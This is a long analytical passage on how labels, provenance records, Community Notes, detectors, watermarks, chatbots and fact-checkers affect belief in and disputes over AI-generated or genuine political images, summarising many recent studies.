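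In an experiment, everyone who learns of the scandal also sees the assigned reply, but many people who hear about a real scandal never hear the denial. If only half of them hear it, the average gain is half as large, other things being equal. Those who do hear it are likely to be people who follow the politician, and Study 4 suggests that the denial is also most likely to win these people back.

The biggest omission from the experiments may be the supporters who pass the claim on. Participants read a denial from the politician himself, who has an obvious reason to lie. Online, the claim often comes from a friend or a stranger with nothing to gain, as it did with the Pretti clip. If supporters call the footage fake, the politician may not have to say anything. He can benefit from any doubt they create and, if the footage turns out to be genuine, point out that he never denied it. When the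 politician stayed silent in the experiments, nobody else spoke up for him, so the experiments can't measure how much a politician gains by keeping quiet while other people call the evidence fake.

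## What labels do to belief and to the quarrel

If every picture carried a reliable label showing how it was made, both accusations would be easier to check. People who shared a fake would have been warned, and anyone dismissing real footage would have to explain away its label. Technology companies and governments have therefore put a lot of effort into labels. But a label could change what people believe about a picture without ending their argument over it, and researchers have studied labels' effects on belief far more than their effects on arguments.

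### Three kinds of label

| Kind | Typical wording | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Process label | "AI-generated" | How somebody made the item |
| Harm label | "Misleading" or "False" | Whether the item could give people a false belief |
| Signed record | "Content Credentials" | Where a file came from and how people have edited it |

A process label, which marks media as made or altered with AI, can't settle whether an event happened. The label is correct for the AI-enhanced picture of Alex Pretti's shooting, although agents did shoot him. A real photograph of a fire in the Amazon, captioned as Los Angeles, should have a harm label, but a process label would be wrong because nobody used AI.

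Process and harm labels are mostly meant for fakes. A signed record can also help show that footage is genuine, because a camera can attach one when it takes the picture.

### How signed records work

The best-known provenance standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) notes that it is not a government or international standard. In 2023, Leica sold the first consumer camera that supported it. Adobe's software and some AI image generators also attach provenance records.

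1. The camera writes a manifest, which is a list of statements about the file, such as the device and the time.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture and adds it to the manifest. A hash is a short string of characters that would almost certainly come out differently if anybody changed the picture.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate links that key to a company or person.
4. If the photographer crops the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a signed record of the edit.
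5. A reader's software calculates the hash again, compares it with the one in the manifest, and checks the signature and the certificate. If everything matches, nobody has changed the picture or its record since the last signature.

The record often disappears before the last step. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and recompressing an image or uploading it to most platforms also removes the record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes this record, or manifest, as evidence when present and "silent when absent". A bystander's clip may never have had a record, or may have lost it on the way to social media, so a missing record is not evidence that the clip is fake.

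According to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), the signature on a valid record certifies that its statements are unchanged and come from a particular key, but not that they are true. Attackers can also strip out a manifest and attach another with different statements. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) adds that valid credentials don't verify whether an event took place. Someone could point a signing camera at a screen showing a deepfake and get a valid record that a photograph was taken that day.

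Even an accurate record can mislead people if an app displays it badly, a problem that *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) examines. Suppose the photographer uses an AI tool to remove a speck of dust from the protest picture, and the record correctly lists the edit. If an app shortens this to "AI used", someone who wants to deny that the protest happened can quote the app.

None of the experiments described below tested signed records on genuine footage. The closest test is the British experiment, in which a credit beside a real press photograph only slightly reduced the share of readers who called the photograph AI-generated. A signed record is much better evidence than a printed credit, but only for readers who notice it and know what it means.

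### What labels do to belief in fakes

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments conducted with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some saw it without a label and others with one of several labels. Participants first rated how likely they would be to share the post, like it, comment on it or look for more information. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed its claims.

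| Experiment | Label | Change in belief (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI-generated | −0.14 |
| 1 | False | −0.23 |
| 1 | Manipulated | −0.27 |
| 2 | Altered, and could mislead | −0.28 |
| 2 | AI-generated, and could mislead | −0.34 |

Every label lowered belief, including those not in the table, but the effects were modest. A drop of 0.14 would move someone from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 44th, and a drop of 0.34 to about the 37th. Participants also said that the "AI-generated" label helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true, although the label only described how the image was made.

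The same label did little to stop people engaging with the posts. Willingness to share fell by 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second, but neither change was significant. The other three labels in the first experiment did reduce sharing.

The earlier formula for sharing suggests one explanation. If a label changes *b*, the fraction of *N* fakes that people believe, the number they share changes by

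*N* × (change in *b*) × (*p* − *q*)

If people share fakes they doubt almost as readily as fakes they believe, a label barely affects sharing. The label also changes belief only slightly, which would itself keep the effect on sharing small.

The result most relevant to arguments comes from Wittenberg and colleagues, who found that the labels, taken together, had no significant effect in either experiment on people's willingness to comment or reply. The confidence intervals make a large average drop unlikely. However, participants only stated their intentions, and wrote no comments that the researchers could have checked for accusations.

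Labels on written arguments seem to do even less. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a short case for or against a policy. Some saw a label attributing it to an AI model, others saw one attributing it to a human expert, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved support by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference, although 92% of participants said they believed them.

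This fits the earlier point that origin matters less for an argument than for a picture. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels make text seem less accurate, but the broader effects were limited, according to its full title.

### What happens to pictures without a label

Wittenberg and colleagues showed each person a single fake, so they couldn't test whether labels on some pictures change how people see the rest. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this with 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Participants saw twelve Instagram-style posts, six with genuine news photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and rated whether each event had taken place. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on half of the AI images, reading "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for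 the other.

Both labels lowered the ratings of labeled images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.27–0.28 standard deviations), roughly twice the effect of the "AI-generated" label in the first American experiment. The two labels worked equally well, but the smaller text under "Misleading" also mentioned AI, which makes the comparison less informative.

After seeing a label on another post, people trusted unlabeled images slightly more, rating them 0.019 higher, about a fifth the size of the direct effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues call this an implied authenticity effect and worry that it could help fakes that platforms miss. The gain was 0.024 for genuine photographs and 0.011 for AI images, and only the first was significant. The two gains didn't differ significantly from each other, so labels may help unlabeled real and fake pictures about equally.

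The gain may be reasonable. In the group without labels, half of the posts were genuine, while in the other groups, six of the nine unlabeled posts were. People who had worked this out would have had good reason to raise their ratings of unlabeled posts by much more than 0.019.

### True stories with AI pictures, and false stories with real ones

Whether a picture is AI-generated and whether the accompanying claim is true are separate questions. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, varied the two independently. They showed 24 posts, six for each combination, to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU and asked whether they believed each claim. One group saw no labels. A second saw a label on every AI image. For another group, the labeling was wrong on a third of the pictures, so some AI images had no label and some genuine photographs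 were marked "AI-generated".

| Picture | Claim | What labels did |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | More people correctly rejected it |
| AI-generated | True | Fewer people believed it |
| Genuine | False | More people believed it |
| Genuine | True | No clear change |

Participants seem to have treated the label as a verdict on the claim. They correctly rejected false claims with AI images slightly more often when the image had a label (84.9%) than when it didn't (82.1%). Overall, though, the groups with labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, with an average d′ of 0.41, compared with 0.47 in the group without labels.

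That overall result depends on the mix of posts. In the experiment, AI images appeared with true claims as often as false ones, and the researchers had to create the true claims by rewriting captions because they couldn't find enough real examples. In a feed where most realistic AI images appear with falsehoods, the same labels could do more good than harm.

The second row of the table matters most for disputes such as the one over Pretti's shooting, where an AI-altered picture showed a real event. A label on such a picture should only return people to what they believed before they saw it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people believed true claims less when the pictures shown with them were labeled than when the same pictures were unlabeled. But they had no group that read the claims without a picture, so they couldn't tell whether belief fell too far.

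### Whether people remember labels

People need to remember a label when the subject comes up again. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this kind of memory. The researchers showed 204 people about fifty short clips of President Biden, some real and some deepfakes that the researchers had made, each captioned "actual video" or "Deepfake". Later in the same session, participants read the statements from the clips and tried to recall which label each had carried.

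Participants correctly identified 93.8% of the deepfakes and 84.2% of the real clips, but all of them saw labels, so nobody knows how well they would have done without them. Some of the fake statements were so outlandish that participants could have guessed they were fake without remembering a label. In one, Biden favored renaming the White House to something more politically correct.

The evidence that labels worked better for people who disliked Biden is weak. In the direct comparison, recall didn't vary significantly with opinions of Biden (*p* = 0.061), party or ideology. Disliking Biden predicted better recall of the deepfakes only in a regression whose predictors were selected from a long list, and it didn't predict recall of the real clips.

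Believability, another predictor in that regression, explains much of the confusion. People who strongly disliked Biden tended to find the fake statements more believable, and people who found them believable were worse at remembering that they were fake. The regression removes this disadvantage by comparing people who found the fakes equally believable, but Biden's opponents still have it outside the regression. Tenhundfeld and colleagues suggest that people more carefully examine a speaker they distrust. If so, Biden's opponents may have lost part of this advantage because they could easily imagine him saying the fake lines.

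Participants also misremembered roughly one in six real clips as deepfakes, although each had been clearly labelled "actual video". If the same happens outside the laboratory, some people will later falsely call real footage fake because they have forgotten the label they saw.

### Explaining how AI was used

An "AI-generated" label causes trouble partly because it covers everything from a removed speck of dust to an invented massacre. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) tested a more detailed alternative in November 2026. Creators using the system choose from a list of AI techniques, explain their purpose, and mark the parts of the picture that AI changed. They can also attach the original. A detector checks each picture for undeclared AI use.

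Fifteen viewers rated nine posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran, some with AI pictures and some with genuine ones. In 26 of the 135 ratings, a viewer was comfortable with how a post disclosed or checked its use of AI but had little trust that the picture was authentic. One said that they trusted AI images less "even if it's proactively disclosed". This is reasonable, since disclosing that a picture of an airstrike was made with AI gives viewers no reason to believe the airstrike happened.

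A companion test with fifteen creators showed that more detailed labels can still be wrong. One creator wrongly chose "audio cleanup" for all three of their pictures, and others picked different techniques for the same image. Eight thought having to give so much detail could discourage people from using AI, though eleven believed the effort would make them more credible.

LeeYouk also raises the question of what happens when a detector wrongly flags someone's work as AI-generated. A photojournalist might have to produce original files to clear their name, and the accusation might keep circulating afterward. One viewer wondered what would happen if real content were "mistaken as AI". LeeYouk didn't count any accusations itself, but it calls for future studies of false accusations and of how reputations recover.

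### How often platforms label

All of these experiments assume that a label is present. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) checked whether labels appear on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They collected 10,722 posts in August 2026 and examined 500 of them by hand. They used the EU's definition of a deepfake, which covers realistic fakes of places and events as well as people.

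The researchers searched for posts using terms such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and identified 43 realistic fakes. The platform had labeled only 14 of them (33%). With so few posts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. It may well be lower for the most convincing fakes, because the researchers counted only posts with clear signs of fabrication. The fakes in their sample had a median of 160,000 views.

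They also uploaded pictures and videos from ten popular AI tools and waited a day to see which ones the platforms labeled automatically.

| Platform | Uploads that got a label |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| X | 7 of 17 |
| Total | 36 of 59 (61%) |

The test should have been easy, since free checking tools could read signals in 15 of the 17 original files. Platforms missed many of those signals and usually stripped them from the files afterwards, although some invisible watermarks survived. Labels can also be hard to find. On Instagram, viewers had to click to see 40% of the AI labels, which appeared only in the post's description.

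The results are still better than those of earlier audits. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a previous upload test in which Instagram labeled only 14% of AI files, though that test used fewer AI tools.

Partial labeling would probably still help. If the German results carried over to these platforms, labeling more than about 17% of AI images would lower average belief in them. Below that, the extra trust in the unlabeled ones would outweigh the benefit. At 33%, the average rating would fall by about 0.018, a fifth of the drop from complete labeling. The threshold is only a rough guide, because seeing fewer labels might also make people less likely to take a missing label as a sign that an image is real.

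### The EU duty in December 2026

Companies in the EU have had to label AI-generated content since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, notes that the duty covers providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Providers must put machine-readable marks in whatever their systems generate, and deployers must visibly disclose realistic fakes.

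Providers whose systems were already on the market had four extra months to add the marks, but that period ended on 2 December. 金融界's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news site, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Systems that only assist with editing and don't substantially change the material are exempt.

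The duty has two large gaps that affect political arguments. The AI Act exempts individuals acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, so a partisan who makes a fake picture of an opponent as a hobby doesn't have to label it. And the Act's marking rules don't require platforms to show viewers the marks that providers embed. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to elections and public debate. It lists prominent labels as one way to do this, but doesn't make them compulsory.

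The end of the extra period may therefore change little for viewers. The upload test took place in September, when older AI systems didn't yet have to mark their output, but most of the files already contained readable marks. The platforms' handling of those marks was the greater weakness.

### Whether labels end arguments

A label is most likely to end an argument when both people accept it and disagree only about how the picture was made. It doesn't settle an argument about what happened or about what sort of person shares such things. It could even help an accuser, who can ask why the other person ignored an obvious warning. Wittenberg and colleagues didn't measure what viewers thought of the person who posted the image, so their experiments can't show how often this happens.

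Labels also get lost when people copy images, as happened with the AI picture of an elderly couple in the French riots. At least one post of the fake picture of a rescued airman carried a label, but the politicians who shared the picture may have seen unlabeled copies.

The loss matters more if people treat a missing label as proof that a picture is real. Suppose platforms label a third of realistic fakes and never label genuine footage. A genuine post is then 1.5 times as likely as a fake to have no label (1 ÷ 0.67). By Bayes' rule, somebody who thought a clip had a 50% chance of being genuine should raise that to 60% after seeing no label, so a missing label is some evidence, but far too little to settle an argument. The German experiment measured the extra trust in unlabeled pictures, but didn't test whether people use a missing label to defend a fake against critics.

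The opposite error, a label on a genuine photograph, would seem to suit people who want to deny what it shows. In the closest measurement, by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people who saw some wrong labels did not do significantly worse on true claims with genuine photographs than people who saw only correct ones (*p* = 0.18). This isn't very reassuring, because only two of the six photographs per person in the comparison had the wrong label, which would dilute any effect on those two. The researchers also avoided clearly partisan posts, so they didn't test people with a political reason to welcome the error. They cite an earlier experiment in which maliciously applied misinformation labels did make authentic content less credible.

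Wrong labels could become more common if platforms rely more on detectors. In a test, the detector in LeeYouk's system caught 54% of AI images and wrongly flagged 4.5% of real ones. If one picture in ten were AI-generated, about 43% of the pictures it flagged would be real. Labels based on embedded signals are less likely to mark a real picture as AI-generated, though they can still exaggerate a minor edit. Meta has replaced its "Made with AI" label with "AI Info", which is less likely to mislead people about a retouched photograph but less informative about a fabricated one.

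Somebody could also mislabel footage on purpose. Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube all let users mark their own uploads as AI-generated, so a partisan could download a genuine clip that hurts their side and repost it with an AI label. The label would then look like an admission that the clip is fake. Chinese rules introduced in September 2025 penalize labeling human-made material as AI-generated, according to Pawelczyk and colleagues.

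People whose work is wrongly labeled have had few ways to challenge the label. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, studied the policies of 40 platforms in spring 2025 and found that only Pinterest and Vimeo offered an appeal. YouTube has since let creators remove labels applied by its internal detector. This protects creators whose work was mislabeled, but it also lets dishonest creators remove correct labels.

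Viewers can also dismiss a label as biased. Höltervennhoff and colleagues held discussions with 18 people before their experiment. Half worried about the power labeling would give a platform or an authority, and some suspected companies of pushing an agenda, but participants generally still wanted labels. The researchers didn't compare supporters of different parties. Wittenberg and colleagues cite research showing that fact-checking labels usually reduce belief, even among people inclined to consider the labels biased. That may not be true of AI labels in a heated dispute. The German study found no clear political differences, but only 27 of its 877 participants were on the right.

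None of these studies counted accusations before and after a platform added labels. The closest evidence is the study of fact-checking notes on X, which found that replies became angrier after a note appeared. But those notes covered all kinds of misleading posts, not just AI-generated ones, and an angry reply doesn't necessarily accuse anyone of being fooled.

The uneven labeling that Rijsbosch and colleagues found would make such a count possible. In their test, Instagram and X labeled pictures from OpenAI's generator while TikTok didn't, and all three labeled pictures from Google's Gemini. Researchers could find political pictures from both generators that people had posted on all three platforms, and count how often commenters called each one AI or mocked the person who shared it. Since all three platforms label the Gemini pictures, comments on those would show how much the platforms'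 users differ when everyone sees a label. If labels calm arguments, the gap in such comments between TikTok and the other two platforms should be larger for the OpenAI pictures than for the Gemini ones, with TikTok having more.

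## Who settles whether a picture is real

When a picture has no label, or people distrust its label, they look for another way to settle the argument. They may point to a note under the post, run the picture through a detector or watermark checker, ask a chatbot, or cite a fact-checker. These methods check different things, so their results can conflict even when each works as designed.

| Judge | What it examines | What its verdict can show |
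|---|---|---|
| Community Notes | Users' ratings of a written explanation | People who usually disagree found the explanation helpful |
| Software detector | Patterns in the pixels | The file resembles AI output |
| Watermark check | A hidden mark in the file | A particular company's AI tool made or altered it |
| Chatbot | The picture, and sometimes web pages | Depends on what it found |
| Fact-checker | The original, other recordings, witnesses | Whether the event happened as claimed |

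### How X decides to show a note

Contributors to Community Notes can propose a short explanation under any post on X. X says it shows the note publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. Contributors don't state their politics. Software infers their viewpoints from their earlier ratings, using a formula that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues set out in *Birdwatch* (2022), a company paper that takes its title from the programme's original name:

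predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. The first term, *μ*, is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and *i*ᵤ is the individual rater's leniency. The terms *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is high when both lean the same way. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the helpfulness that leniency and viewpoint don't explain. The software finds the values that best reproduce all the ratings, and X shows notes with a high enough *i*ₙ.

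Suppose *μ* is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and their viewpoints are either −1 or +1. Ninety raters at −1 call a note helpful, and ten at +1 call it unhelpful. Giving the note a viewpoint of −0.5 explains every rating, so its *i*ₙ is 0 despite 90% approval. On a second note, 70% of the raters on each side call it helpful. Viewpoint can't explain that, so its *i*ₙ is 0.2 and it ranks higher. The real model also pulls all values towards zero, which matters most for notes with few ratings. The formula is still in use. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) scored notes with X's published version in May 2026.

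The formula uses no information about the picture itself. A published note shows that both sides found an explanation helpful, which is usually a good sign but would not prevent a mistake that both sides share. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues explain in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) that X publishes only notes that call a post misleading. A post sharing the genuine clip of Alex Pretti therefore could not have received a note confirming it. People defending the clip could only have proposed notes on the posts that called it AI.

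### What notes say about AI pictures

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) analysed about 150,000 pairs of notes and posts involving images or videos. Real media with a misleading caption or context accounted for 60% of the notes on images and 76% of those on videos, while AI-generated media accounted for 16% and 13%.

About 11% of the notes mentioned AI, compared with under 1% of the posts, so readers of these posts mostly heard about AI from the critics rather than the people who shared the pictures. Of the notes on AI-generated images, 60.6% mentioned AI or a particular AI tool. This figure depends partly on the method. The researchers sorted the pictures using phrases such as "AI-generated" in the notes, along with a language model's analysis of the post and note, so a fake was harder to classify correctly if its note never mentioned AI.

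The same method makes mistaken notes hard to find. If a note wrongly called a genuine photograph AI, the photograph would probably have ended up among the AI images. Of the notes on miscaptioned images, 2.5% mentioned AI. Some of those may have wrongly called a real picture fake, but others may have said that the picture was not AI. Nobody seems to have counted how often notes wrongly call genuine photographs AI.

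Posts with AI videos took longer to get a first note than posts with miscaptioned ones, with a median of 11.3 hours against 9.1. But raters more often agreed on a verdict for at least one note on the AI videos, doing so for 36% of those posts against 30% of the posts with miscaptioned videos. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that visible flaws make AI videos easier to judge. If so, AI videos should become harder to judge as those flaws disappear.

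In an earlier study, *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) used only notes that raters had found helpful. They collected 82,076 misleading posts from January 2023 to January 2025 and classed 7.3% as AI-generated. Compared with other misleading posts, the AI-generated ones came more often from small accounts but were more likely to go viral, and the people who posted them tended to be more partisan. A language model rated the AI-generated posts less believable and less harmful than the others, though its input already identified every post as misleading.

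Studies that require a helpful note also leave out fakes that divide raters along party lines, because notes on those fakes aren't published. The pictures people fight over most could therefore be more believable than the ones Drolsbach and colleagues studied.

### Late notes and missing notes

About nine in ten Community Notes proposed on X never appear. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that X displayed 10.0% of 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024, and Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* puts the share at 10.9%. A person who shared a fake can't reasonably cite the absence of a note as proof that the picture is real.

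Published notes often appear late. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found an average delay of 65.7 hours after the post, although a minority of very slow notes probably raises that average. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before the first note and another 7.2 hours before a verdict. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that about 80% of a post's engagement has typically happened by the time a note becomes visible.

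To speed up the process, X has allowed AI programs to write notes since July 2025. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, X also announced a pilot of a new scoring method that November, after criticism of the delays. But the bottleneck seems to be rating notes rather than writing them. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) found that submissions grew 1.59 times between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. Together, these figures imply that the total number of ratings rose by only about 3%.

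A note can also disappear after it appears, as 30.2% of the displayed notes in *Consensus Stability* did. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra that asked its 160,000-plus subscribers to vote down a note on its false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note lost its helpful status after about a day. Nearly a third of displayed notes disappear anyway, so the timing doesn't prove that the campaign worked.

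Such a campaign could work, though. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that the software treats new raters as neutral until it has enough ratings to estimate their viewpoint, and that support from apparently neutral raters raises a note's score. They propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings track the quality of notes. On data from before the 2024 election, their version needed 26–40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy and resisted simulated attacks better.

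Other crowds judge the picture itself. On the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, people guess whether an image is AI-generated, and a bot tallies the guesses after 12 hours. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) could check the tally's accuracy for only 329 of 898 posts, because the answer had to come from the person who submitted the image. In a political dispute, people are usually arguing about whether to believe that person.

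### Software detectors

A detector gives a file a score, and most users read anything above 50% as "fake". Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested academic, government and commercial detectors, along with chatbots, on 232 images and 173 videos from American political disputes. These included crude edits, as well as genuine media that people had called fake.

Most of the items were fake, so a program that labeled everything fake would have been correct on 86% of the images and 82% of the videos. Only four of the nine commercial tools beat that on images, and none of the three that accepted videos beat it on videos. The three government detectors did worst, and one missed 99% of the fake images.

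Lin and colleagues report the share of fakes that each tool missed, but not the share of genuine items it wrongly flagged, the figure that matters to someone defending real footage. Subtracting the missed fakes from each tool's total errors gives the number of false alarms.

| Tool | Material | Fakes missed | Genuine items called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | Images | 11 of 199 | 4 of 32 |
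| Hive Moderation | Images | 37 of 200 | 1 of 32 |
| F3Net (academic) | Images | 5 of 173 | 15 of 15 |
| Hive Moderation | Videos | 93 of 141 | 3 of 32 |
| AI or Not | Videos | 24 of 141 | 19 of 32 |

(The paper lists 18 genuine images and 27 genuine videos, but its percentages fit 32 of each. F3Net judged only pictures with a detectable face.)

F3Net had the highest image accuracy of any academic detector, but it seems to have labeled every genuine image fake. On videos, Hive labeled two thirds of the fakes real. The paper's text describes Hive's error as flagging real videos, which reverses the paper's own definition. All these rates are rough because there were so few genuine items. If a detector wrongly flags one of 32 genuine items, its true false alarm rate could be as high as about 16%.

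The academic detectors also flagged at least 21 of 28 genuine videos. The researchers took ten frames from each video and counted the video as fake if any frame scored above 50%. Under that rule, a detector that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine frames would flag about 65% of genuine videos, if its errors were independent from frame to frame. A user who tests screenshots until one comes back "AI" is following much the same rule.

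Detectors also go out of date. Chrysidis and colleagues tested three detectors on images from X. One, RINE, caught 75% of the AI images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. False alarms stayed fairly stable, so the tools mainly got worse at catching fakes. A "real" verdict from an old detector therefore becomes less reliable each year.

### Watermark checks

A watermark check looks for a mark that an AI company put in the file. At the end of September 2026, an account on X posted a video of a police officer freeing a bear cub from a motorway barrier. A Lead Stories fact-checker ran the video through Hive, which rated it 92.7% likely to be AI-generated. She then uploaded a still to OpenAI's Verify tool, which found a SynthID watermark and identified the video as OpenAI's (*FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub*, 2026).

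The watermark was better evidence than Hive's score. The score measures how closely a video resembles AI-generated media, and the chance that a flagged video is fake also depends on how common fakes are. An AI tool adds the watermark, so genuine camera footage has one only if somebody has run it through such a tool.

A missing watermark doesn't prove that a picture is real. Other companies have adopted Google's SynthID watermark, but according to Google's help page, its Gemini chatbot can recognise only content made with Google's tools. Someone who checked the bear video with Gemini would have learned that it wasn't made with Google's tools, and might have concluded that it was real. Some generators add no watermark, and editing or compression can damage one.

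A detected watermark, like an "AI-generated" label, doesn't show how much of the picture AI changed. A partisan could also run a genuine photograph through an AI editor that adds a watermark, then post the marked copy as proof that the original was fake. Finding an earlier copy without the mark would expose the trick.

### Chatbots

Chatbots are easier to use than detectors, and contributors to Community Notes now cite them. Grok, the chatbot built into X, accounted for 46.8% of the mentions of specific AI systems in the notes on images. Some contributors presumably mean that Grok made the picture, but others link to Grok's answers as evidence. Readers may mistake a note based on a chatbot's answer for an independent human judgement.

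Chrysidis and colleagues also tested chatbot models on about 21,700 images from X, half of them AI-generated. The last column below applies Bayes' rule, assuming that one image in ten is AI-generated.

| Model or detector | AI images caught | Real images called AI | "AI" verdicts right at one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 55.0% | 15.1% | 29% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 52.3% | 21.2% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 | 70.2% | 31.0% | 20% |
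| BFree (best of the detectors) | 52.7% | 27.8% | 17% |

None of the models did better than untrained people. GPT-5-mini's results give a d′ of about 1.16 and Grok's about 0.86, while people judging political images scored about 1.27, though on different pictures. These models are older and lighter than the best chatbots of late 2026. The test may also understate their ability, since some pictures were probably mislabeled. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 91–92% of the labels for these two kinds of image.

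Chatbots also differ in which mistake they tend to make. On the political images in *Fit for Purpose?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 28 of 200 fakes and flagged one of 32 genuine images as fake, by the same subtraction as before. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13 fakes but flagged 13 of the 32 genuine images.

These differences let a partisan ask several chatbots and keep the answer they want. Suppose someone wants to hear that a damaging but genuine photograph is AI-generated, and asks four chatbots that each wrongly flag 15% of genuine images. If their errors were unrelated, there would be a 48% chance that at least one gave the desired answer. The errors probably overlap, which lowers that figure, but the user can also reword the question and ask again. People who see a screenshot of the favourable answer won't see the others.

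A chatbot that judges a picture from the pixels alone gives the user nothing to check. It can be more useful when it searches the web. If it finds the photographer's original post or a news report with other pictures from the scene, the user can open that page instead of trusting the chatbot.

### What fact-checkers look at besides the pixels

Fact-checkers use all of these tools, but their strongest evidence usually comes from outside the file. Birdwatch's developers cite research on "lateral reading", which means leaving a page to check other sources. In that research, professional fact-checkers did this more than students or historians with doctorates, which may be why they evaluated online information better.

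Outside evidence for the genuine clip of Pretti included a second recording of the scuffle, and for the crowd in Detroit it included other people's pictures. Chrysidis and colleagues reproduce a note pointing out that an AI-generated image of a building didn't match satellite pictures of the supposed location. This kind of evidence doesn't weaken as generators improve, because a more realistic fake can't change what a satellite or a bystander recorded. It can also show whether the event happened, as the bystanders' videos of Pretti's shooting did.

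The other judges depend on fact-checking more than they seem to. About a third of Community Notes cite a fact-checking source, according to research that Razuvayevskaya and colleagues mention. Lin and colleagues needed fact-checks to establish the correct answers for their detector test. Ten professional annotators first judged each item without looking anything up. Experts in political deepfakes then reviewed the doubtful cases and every item that at least one annotator had called real. They used fact-checks and their knowledge of the events and the accounts that had posted the material.

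Fact-checkers fail when there is no evidence outside the file. If the only witness to an event filmed it and anonymously posted a compressed copy, a careful fact-checker may have to call the clip unverified. Many of the outside verifications in Lin and colleagues' database read "unclear either way". Fact-checkers are also few and slow, and they choose which claims to check, so a partisan can accept each verdict and still call the selection biased.

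### Whether partisans accept a verdict against their side

Many people distrust fact-checkers before seeing their ruling. Wojcik and colleagues cite an older survey in which about 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers would favour one side. A small Italian experiment gives little reason to expect that people will defer to a computer program instead, even though it might seem more neutral.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias*, Manghi had 76 people at a university laboratory in Rome judge the truth of 30 short written news items without pictures. For the last ten, the screen also showed an AI system's estimate of the probability that the item was true. The estimates came from Grok, but participants were told only that they came from an AI. Accuracy was 84% just before the estimates appeared and 80% with them, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

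Errors were more closely tied to politics when participants could see the AI's verdict. In the first ten items, when the wrong answer suited their politics, participants at the far end of the political scale were about 6 percentage points more likely to make a mistake than those in the middle. With the verdict on screen, the difference was about 15 points. Participants could earn €5 for a correct answer, so they had some reason to answer accurately rather than favour their side.

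The verdicts may not have caused the increase, because they always came last and with different news items. Nobody judged those items without a verdict, so the items themselves may have provoked more bias. Participants also made more mistakes when the AI's estimate was close to 50%, but items that are hard for an AI to classify may be hard for people too. The safest conclusion is that the verdicts didn't remove partisan errors.

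Evidence from larger groups is more encouraging about Community Notes. Wojcik and colleagues surveyed representative samples of Twitter users and found that notes chosen by the formula made people less likely to agree with misleading claims. People with different politics also found these notes helpful. In tests on the platform, people who saw a note on a post were 25–34% less likely to like or repost it. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which Democrats and Republicans trusted notes more than labels written by a platform.

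Readers on both sides accept the notes partly because X shows only those that both sides already like, and so shows none on the pictures that divide people most. Contributors are more likely to rate a note unhelpful when its author is from the other party, according to research cited by Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, and some researchers doubt that the formula can handle the most polarised posts at all.

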